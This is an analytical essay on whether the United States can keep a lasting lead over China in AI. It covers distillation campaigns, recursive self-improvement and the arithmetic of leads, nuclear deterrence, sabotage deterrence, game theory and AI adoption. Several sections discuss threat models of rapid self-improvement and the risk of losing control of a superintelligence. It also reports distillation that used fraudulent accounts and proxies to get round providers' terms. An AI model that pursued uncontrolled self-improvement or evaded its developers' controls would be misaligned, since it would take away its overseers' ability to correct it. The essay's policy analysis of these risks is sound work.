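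Chinese developers have kept up with a fast-moving frontier, which is impressive, but the word "gaining" wrongly suggests that they have steadily closed the gap. The American lead has persisted on all of these measures and has stayed under a year on each.

### How knowledge reaches a follower

Leads in AI are short partly because so much of the knowledge is public. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Open weights go further by letting developers build directly on another company's finished model. Arbel and Tokson note that DeepSeek built the smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models, and that Meta in turn reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

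Researchers who change jobs bring their new employers information that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Arbel and Tokson count this among the main channels through which knowledge spreads, though they don't try to measure it.

They also expect espionage if the competition becomes a true race. Model weights are files on networked computers in private data centres, which makes them easier to steal than nuclear secrets in a guarded government building. Intruders have already taken proprietary data from at least one major AI company. Stealing a frontier model's weights would almost eliminate the lag for that model, but the thief would still have to learn how to train the next one.

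American officials now talk most about distillation. The follower sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the answers include the reasoning that led to them, the new model can learn that too. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to make a model reason well, and developers everywhere legitimately distill their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms.

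Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, involving more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They add that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. In September 2026, American security agencies also named Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and says that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies reportedly extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text), partly through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" that hid where the requests came from.

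It's hard to tell how much of China's progress distillation explains. The House committees attribute much of the progress to it. But developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion from distillation can't supply most of the information in a model. Those tokens must be valuable because of their quality, for instance as examples of how to work through a long problem.

The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of whether Chinese developers depend on distillation. American companies had strengthened their defences against it, and for about two months no Chinese developer released a flagship model that attracted much notice. Many people took this as proof that the Chinese companies had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The columnist She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) called it the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on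 distillation, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("Chinese models quiet for two months: did Kimi K3.1 Pro save face?"). Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's jump in ability to original changes in the model's architecture.

"Entirely" does seem wrong. It's still unclear how much distillation helped, since Moonshot could have collected its data before the defences were in place, or found a way to bypass them.

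### How DeepSeek followed o1

Followers can also learn from a product that something is possible, without copying any part of it. Before September 2024, chatbots normally began answering straight away. Researchers had long suspected that models would do better if they used more computing power to work through a problem first, but they didn't know how far this would go. OpenAI's o1, released that month, showed that the approach worked, and rivals could then move people and chips onto it with confidence.

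Raschka counts 130 days from OpenAI's release of a preview of o1, on 12 September 2024, to DeepSeek's release of R1, on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and training strengthened the reasoning that led to correct answers. DeepSeek published the method and the weights, which made the work easier for later developers.

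Knowing that an approach works helps a team persist through failures that would otherwise persuade it to stop, which matters a lot in a field where most experiments fail. Arbel and Tokson treat o1 as their best example of a leader helping its rivals advance. They argue that much of the American lead had rested on chips, data and money, and that o1 both narrowed the gap and shifted the competition towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate for themselves.

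According to the American security agencies, however, DeepSeek had been running organised distillation campaigns since at least 2024, aimed partly at reasoning, and used the results to train R1. If so, DeepSeek learned from American models' answers as well as from the news that o1 worked. A company can close the fraudulent accounts used for distillation, but it can't stop rivals from learning that a product works once it is on sale.

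### Why lithography is different

Some technical leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography as the strongest counterexamples to their view that knowledge leaks. ASML's EUV machines use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

The principles behind EUV machines are not secret, but a rival lacks the industrial capacity, the enormous amount of capital, and the tacit knowledge of engineers who have spent years getting the parts to work together. A chipmaker that buys a machine can study it, but still has to find or create suppliers able to make thousands of precise components. AI models are easier to copy because each answer gives the customer a little material for training another model.

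A technical lead lasts when it depends on things that are slow to build and hard to write down. Chips and data centres fit that description much better than model designs and training methods, which mostly do not. Even Arbel and Tokson, who oppose racing, accept that a lasting lead would probably have to come from chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity.

### Whether going faster also speeds up China

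Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster the United States develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems. Suppose China always follows five months behind. If American companies reach some ability a year earlier than they otherwise would, China does too, so the lead is still five months and both countries have had a year less to prepare. AISI cares about the gap because it is the time defenders have to fix their systems before the same hacking ability is available to everyone without safeguards.

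A burst of progress in the United States in 2026 did not leave China's best developer further behind. That spring, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would make similar jumps. In November, the Chinese developer released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 from June.

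That doesn't prove that the American burst caused the Chinese one. Chinese labs have able researchers and would have improved anyway, and both explanations predict about the same lag. The stronger claim, that racing shrinks the lead, has less support. R1 is the main example, and the gap has not shrunk reliably since.

People who want the United States to press on reply that ideas are not enough without compute. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that leading Chinese developers have repeatedly named access to compute, which American export controls restrict, as a core constraint on competing at the frontier. Smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation only partly ease this constraint, and Washington could make all three harder. On this view, the follower can copy each advance but is always late, because the leader has the chips to make the next one first.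 The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

Compute probably explains why Chinese labs follow more often than they lead, because finding a method takes many more failed experiments than repeating it. A shortage of chips therefore holds a follower back less than one might expect. Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, yet Chinese labs are only months behind. Plentiful chips also don't guarantee a good model. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

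The shortage of computing power may matter more once a model is finished and people want to use it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later. The company had built one of the best models in the world but didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone who wanted it.

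## Whether a lead could become permanent

A lead of a few months helps in business and in hacking, but it doesn't let one country dominate another. The strongest case for racing is that a small lead could bring dominance once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In this scenario, whichever country was slightly ahead at the start would improve its models faster than its rival and widen its lead. It would then use its better AI to gain military or economic dominance, and use that dominance to stop anyone else from catching up.

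A lead can become permanent only if all of these steps hold. Someone who finds that unlikely may still want to race, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The comparison fails if racing makes a disaster more likely, as many critics believe it does.

### Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and Amodei

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. He was asking whether a single project could ever get that far ahead, not recommending that anyone try.

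Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into advice for the American government in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought automated AI researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction about superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

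Later in 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente strategy" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep key hardware from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and would share the technology's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Eventually even its rivals would be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. His plan needs a large lead, but the lead could be temporary if the coalition used it to strike a lasting bargain.

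His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out in January 2026. Semafor summarises its advice as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wanted democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", but never for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

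### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and that the follower is always *L* months behind. The leader fits *L/d* doublings into that time, so it is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

A six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

There is no single measure of capability, but several related quantities have known growth rates. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI (2026) also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every 5.2 months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks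 take people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months, but has doubled about every 3.5 months with recent models.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Ratio for a 3-month lead | Ratio for a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the largest data centre | 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Compute used to train frontier models | 5.2 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Length of tasks that models complete | 3.5 months | 1.8 | 3.3 |
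| Capability under rapid self-improvement (hypothetical) | 1 month | 8 | 64 |

Based on measured trends, a six-month lead gives a two- to threefold advantage. That advantage is real, but countries have outspent rivals on their militaries by much larger factors without making them submit.

If both countries improve at the same steady rate, the ratio between their capabilities also stays the same. For the ratio to grow, the leader has to speed up before the follower does. Suppose both countries double their capability every six months, with the follower six months behind. The leader then reaches a point where AI takes over the research and capability doubles every month. Over the next six months, the leader doubles six times and the follower once, so the ratio grows from 2 to 64. The follower then reaches the same point and speeds up too, and the ratio stops growing.

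Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors will soon catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. That is right if the leader has slowed down by then. Otherwise, the follower stays six months and a factor of 64 behind, and the leader has those six months to use its advantage.

### If discoveries get harder or chips run short

AI self-improvement doesn't have to accelerate. Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI twice as capable does twice as much research in a month. Discoveries usually get harder as the easy ones run out, so suppose too that each doubling of capability takes *k* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if *k* is less than 2.

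The outcome depends on whether *k* is above or below 2. If the first doubling takes six months and *k* is 1.6, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the first ten take about 27 months. If *k* is 2.4, each takes longer, and the first ten take about 13 years. A lead of fixed length then gives a smaller advantage every year. By the time a doubling takes two years, a six-month lead makes the leader only 19 percent more capable.

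Nobody has measured *k* well enough to settle this. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns because they are the norm in technology, and because each tenfold increase in compute has tended to improve models by about the same amount, rather than tenfold. Their expectation is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from a period when people did the research. If AI systems do the research, a better model might also increase the number and quality of researchers.

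The supply of chips could limit the speed of AI research instead. Researchers test ideas by training models, and even a brilliant AI doing the research would have to wait for the results. If half of a project's time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, even instantaneous thinking would only double the project's speed.

Some ideas also need a lot of compute before their advantage becomes clear. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a comparison in which the transformer, in small experiments, used compute about six times as efficiently as the design it replaced. With a hundred times more compute, the advantage was 28-fold. A lab with clever AI researchers but no extra chips would miss much of that gain.

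*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) suggests, however, that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic innovation dramatically. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. But the amount needed for the more compute-intensive innovations was doubling every year.

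If hardware determines how fast AI improves, the first row of the table is the best guide, and a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.8. Sudden dominance is then much less likely, but a lead is easier to keep because chips and data centres are much harder to copy than algorithms. People who want a lasting American lead therefore have reason to hope that hardware matters most, although they usually describe a scenario in which software advances faster than hardware.

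### How fast AI has been speeding up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. He said the main reason was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

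This break looks like the start of self-improvement, but ordinary research and a delayed increase in compute could also have produced it without much help from AI. In a forum thread, *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Research and compute explain the timing at least as well as self-improvement does, and if they are the cause, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

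Loss is also an incomplete measure. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. Presumably loss can also fall without a matching gain in capability. Two broad indices of capability show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

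Capability indices show earlier accelerations. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures, at about the time developers began training models to reason at length. The forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, argues that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If reasoning gave both companies the same one-time boost at different dates, Anthropic's later acceleration isn't evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

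A more direct approach is to ask how much of the research AI already does. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa estimates in METR's *Notes* that this implies coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. This doesn't mean that progress has doubled, because the supply of chips for experiments hasn't kept pace. Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers were noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Better estimates are scarce because tests of AI research often use simplified problems, and experiments that compare researchers with and without AI are very hard to run (METR,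 2026).

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms, more than bigger training runs, had driven the growth in capabilities in recent years. This makes rapid self-improvement more plausible, since software can improve without new factories, but it also makes a lead harder to keep, since algorithms leak. The improvement Kaplan credits to algorithms may include better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. A follower can get good training data by distilling a leader's models.

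AI is clearly speeding up AI research, but it is much less clear that the process is now self-sustaining. The American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months and hasn't yet widened.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A country that pulled far ahead would still face its rival's nuclear missiles. Katzke and Futerman say the whole argument depends on this point, because a superintelligence gives no decisive military advantage if the other side can still credibly threaten to retaliate.

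Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, allowing an attacker to destroy them first, or could design a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would have to work almost perfectly. An attack that destroyed 99 percent of an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave six, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States would risk even one major city to win a war with China.

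The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that a country could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so hacking can't easily disrupt them. New weapons also take time to build and approve. Graylin says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify an AI model for its most sensitive work, which is longer than the American lead.

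Some people reply that humans can't know what a superintelligence could do, any more than gorillas could guess how humans might defeat them. That's fair, but it is a poor basis for a plan, because a government would have to risk its cities on a technique it couldn't test in advance. A rival that merely feared such a technique might also become quicker to launch its missiles in a crisis.

A country could become economically dominant over China without disarming it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A country could outgrow its rival if it reached that pace well before the rival did. But that advantage depends on how quickly factories, hospitals and offices adopt AI. Katzke and Futerman think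 that if AI spreads gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states will probably keep rough military parity.

The leader would also have to make its advantage last. Graylin points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. The United States didn't use its bombs to stop the Soviet Union from building one. He thinks a lead in superintelligence could disappear within weeks or months unless the United States was willing to launch an all-out first strike.

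The comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring if AI advances faster than they did. If capability doubled every six months, a four-year lead would make the leader's AI 256 times as capable as its rival's. The leader might also have gentler options than a first strike, such as Amodei's bargain or quiet sabotage of its rival's computers. Using them would be a political decision, and the American record from 1945 to 1949 suggests that a government might choose not to.

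### Deterrence by sabotage

The country that is behind might act before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that great powers would sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's effort to build a system that could dominate them. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 commission; and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI.

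They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable because they need large data centres, which spies can find and hackers can attack. Missile strikes would be the last resort. The authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not calling for attacks. They contrast MAIM with proposals to seize a "strategic monopoly" through superintelligence. If they are right, a permanent lead is unlikely because no great power would let another get one.

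Rendall and colleagues doubt the threat would work. It isn't clear that cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. Many officials also regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States did risk nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

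By then, officials might have very little time to respond. If capability doubled every month and they took three months to agree on a response, they would face a system eight times as capable as the one that first alarmed them.

*Against racing to AGI* is more sympathetic to deterrence, but expects it to slow AI down rather than stop it. It also argues that if companies made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage, only ballistic missiles could threaten them, and the stand-off would become dangerously unstable. Yet a country that wants to keep its lead needs that same security to prevent theft.

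### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the race's premises that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival. If Chinese spies could penetrate the project, China would keep pace and the United States would gain little. If they couldn't, China would have a reason to attack before the project was finished.

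The United States could escape this dilemma in three ways, none of them good. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no rival to beat. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centres, their power use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

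Winning would also be dangerous. A decisive advantage requires a very rapid jump in capability, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people, perhaps a company's leaders or part of the security services, overwhelming power over their own country. That could end the American democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

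Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think that both governments should prefer mutual restraint. They model the choice as a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does best by matching its rival's choice. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is more than one in nine. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is better whatever the rival does. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

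The result depends heavily on the payoffs assigned. Someone who believes in Amodei's entente would give a world led by democracies much more than 2 points. At 8 points, a government would need to think its rival more than one-third likely to hold back for restraint to be the better choice. At more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and racing always looks better. So the disagreement is partly about how likely a country is to survive winning the race, which game theory can't settle.

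Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state races anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10 percent would lead it to stop.

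That makes it important for each side to see what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that a superintelligence project could be detected because it should need enormous data centres, although they concede that better algorithms could make one harder to spot. Kaplan has since reported that outsiders usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used to train its models. If outsiders misjudge how much compute an American company uses, governments will struggle to judge a rival's secret project.

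Amodei now wants to slow AI self-improvement without giving up the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with talks with China and continued export controls. His 2024 strategy depended on building AI quickly, while the new one would preserve the lead in months but reduce the advantage in capability that each month gives. If China didn't adopt similar limits, it could catch up while the US slowed down, so the plan depends heavily on export controls holding it back in the meantime.

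## Inventing AI and putting it to use

If no country's lead becomes permanent, a lot will depend on how each country's companies, hospitals and government offices use AI. This casts doubt on premise 2, that leadership depends on having the best systems. A country could build the best systems and make little use of them, while another grew rich on systems it had bought, copied or downloaded.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest case for this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that in past industrial revolutions, the country that spread a new technology through its whole economy gained the most, whether or not the technology was invented there.

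### Ding's theory of general-purpose technologies

Ding argues against the leading-sectors theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of his book, describes this as the conventional view that a country becomes a great power by pioneering new technology in a few key industries. On that theory, observers should watch who makes the breakthroughs.

Ding focuses instead on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, gives his three criteria for such a technology: it has a lot of room to improve, many industries can use it, and it combines well with other inventions.

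At first, such a technology does little for productivity, because businesses have to reorganise before they gain much from it. Factory owners often began by replacing their steam engine with one large electric motor, keeping the belts and shafts that drove every machine. The bigger gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. A country that gets through this slow period faster than its rivals has higher productivity growth across most industries, and after some years its economy is larger and more efficient than theirs.

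Ding thinks the speed at which a technology spreads depends mainly on "skill infrastructure", the education and training that teach large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply it. In Britain during the first industrial revolution, mechanics' institutes held evening lectures, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanisation then spread well beyond any single industry.

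In the late nineteenth century German chemists made the famous discoveries, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. American companies used machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and applied basic chemical processes more widely than the Germans did.

Japan is the most useful case because the two theories predict different outcomes there. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other advanced industries in the 1980s, so Japan should have overtaken the United States if the leading-sectors theory were right, but it did not. Ding's explanation is that computers spread faster and further through the American economy, which had more people trained in software, and that this produced the productivity boom of the 1990s.

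On AI, Ding gives less weight to China's research spending, publications and patents than to its weaknesses in software engineering and in getting businesses to adopt digital technology. He concluded in 2024 that the United States was "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI". He also told The Wire China that the United States was better than China at spreading key technologies. He was therefore fairly optimistic about the United States, though he rejects the usual reason for expecting it to win.

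His claim is also narrower than the book's title suggests. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a trade policy think tank in Brussels, he said he was asking how technology contributed to Britain's rise as a great power, if it was the main cause, and wasn't offering a complete explanation of that rise.

### Objections to the theory

Three industrial revolutions and a few great powers are a small sample, and the countries differed in many ways besides how they trained engineers. In the reviews by Drezner and colleagues, David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had far fewer people. China has four times America's population, so it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the output per person.

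Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, since a large population also costs a lot to support and police. Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65 percent. China has four times as many people as America, so it produces roughly a sixth as much per person. This is a good answer to the claim that Japan was too small to be a real challenger, but it doesn't show that computers, rather than Japan's weak economic policy, made the difference. Ding does have some evidence beyond the great powers, from a statistical comparison of software training and computerisation in a larger group of countries.

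Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. The gains may also take decades, longer than most politicians plan for. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen add that Ding doesn't specify which training institutions work, so there is a risk of calling them effective just because the technology spread. Ding concedes that he leaves the details open. He suggests that governments neglect diffusion partly because its benefits are thinly spread, whereas support for a leading industry creates a small group of winners who will lobby for more.

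Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers. This seems to me the wrong place to be brief, since the whole theory turns on a shortage of skilled people.<br>

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't train electricians, an AI agent may be able to write the software that connects it to a company's records and then show the staff how to use it. If so, a country could make up for a shortage of engineers with better agents, and having the best models would matter more than Ding's history suggests. AI that does AI research is even harder for his theory to explain, because a developer benefits from using it internally before the rest of the economy has adopted anything. His theory is more convincing where AI has to work through factories, hospitals and power grids, which people still have to rebuild or reorganise.

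### China's AI+ targets

China's government has set numerical targets for AI adoption. The State Council released its AI+ initiative on 26 August 2025. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), an English translation by a Georgetown University research centre, summarises the initiative as encouraging AI adoption in virtually every industry and segment of society. The six priority areas are science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation.

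The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Rhodium Group dates the second target to 2029, but the official text gives 2030. Rhodium rightly calls the targets vague and difficult to quantify, because the sentence that sets them gives no denominator for the percentages.

An AI adoption rate depends on what officials count. A factory where every worker owns a phone with an AI assistant, but no machine or office uses AI, scores 100 percent if they count people with AI devices and zero if they count companies that use AI in production. Chinese official sources disagree on what the rate covers. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) applies it to devices and agents. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*,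 an article from China's Science and Technology Daily, applies it to adoption in the six priority areas, but one of those is global cooperation, where an adoption rate makes little sense.

Local governments have set their own targets. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the city's action plan for AI+, promises more than 70 percent by 2026 and more than 80 percent by 2027. Officials who compete to meet a loosely defined target have a strong incentive to choose a generous definition, so news that China has reached 70 percent would not mean much by itself.

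Some sector goals are easier to check. The manufacturing plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Counting these model factories would show little about how ordinary factories use AI.

### RAND's study of 1,181 companies

On 17 August 2026 the RAND Corporation published *AI Development in the United States and China*, which compares 743 American companies that develop AI with 438 Chinese ones. RAND built a dataset of these companies and left out those that only use AI. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, calls the study a survey, but RAND didn't send out questionnaires.

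*美智库* ("American think tank"; 刘, 2026), an abridged Chinese translation, describes how the researchers gathered 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. They kept for-profit companies with headquarters in either country and direct evidence of developing their own AI. In January and February 2026, AI search agents, running mostly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, looked up each company's products, methods and markets. People checked 25 randomly chosen companies without seeing the agents' answers, and the researchers dropped any variable on which the people and the agents often disagreed.

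The two industries use similar methods. About 19 percent of the companies in each country develop foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. But the industries serve quite different markets. The numbers of companies in the table below are estimates from RAND's percentages, rounded to the nearest five.

| Field | Share of US companies | Share of Chinese companies | US companies | Chinese companies |
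|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 110 | 130 |
| Transport | 15% | 26% | 110 | 115 |
| Energy | 6% | 12% | 45 | 55 |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 55 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 210 | 75 |
| Scientific research | 10% | 5% | 75 | 20 |
| Cybersecurity | 7% | 3% | 50 | 15 |

China and the United States have similar numbers of AI companies in manufacturing, transport and energy. RAND found many more AI developers in the United States overall, so these companies make up a larger share of China's total. Press coverage has concentrated on the shares, which make China look far ahead in the physical economy. China's lead in humanoid robots and America's lead in healthcare are large by either measure.

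The Chinese numbers are minimums because Chinese companies publish less about themselves. Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), a commentary on the study, also notes that the evidence came mainly from English-language sources. RAND couldn't establish how 60 percent of the Chinese companies train their models, compared with 35 percent of the American ones. A count of companies also ignores their size, so the carmaker BYD, which trains its own driving models, counts the same as a small start-up.

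About 57 percent of the Chinese developers belong to a larger, diversified group, compared with 29 percent of the American ones, and Chinese developers more often build AI only for use inside their own group. Huxiu points out that many are in effect departments of carmakers, appliance makers, telecoms operators or the state power grid. This matters for adoption because an AI team inside a carmaker already has a production line to work on, while an independent start-up has to find a customer willing to give it access.

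### Access, use and measurable gain

A company has access to AI when its staff can use it, and it uses AI when they rely on it for real work. It gains from AI when it can show lower costs, better results or more output for the same effort. People arguing about which country is ahead often switch between access, use and gains.

*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) argues that deployment will decide the contest and that China may already be years ahead. It reports that only 40 percent of American and European companies have integrated AI into their work, and cites an MIT report in which 95 percent of American deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss. Its examples from China include 260 hospitals with DeepSeek's models and 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction.

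The comparison is lopsided because Klaassen and McDonald give neither the share of Chinese companies that use AI nor a Chinese counterpart to the 95 percent figure. Installing DeepSeek in a hospital gives doctors access to it, but doesn't show how many consult it or whether patients do better. The ports are stronger evidence, since the terminals are in operation and they say automation has cut the time ships spend there. The 95 percent figure also needs careful reading, because a deployment can save staff time without visibly affecting a company's profits, especially in its first year.

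They also cite a 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 percent in the United States. The poll is weak evidence about use, because people use plenty of technology they don't trust. Trust probably does make adoption easier, though.

Industrial robots are easier to count, and China accounted for 54 percent of the world's new installations in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap*, a summary of Stanford's AI Index for 2026. China also has the largest installed base, according to *Embodied AI* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Yet the Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) calls China a secondary player in making these machines, because Japanese and European firms have about 85 percent of the traditional market. This fits Ding's theory, since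 Chinese factories are benefiting from a technology that other countries still lead in producing.

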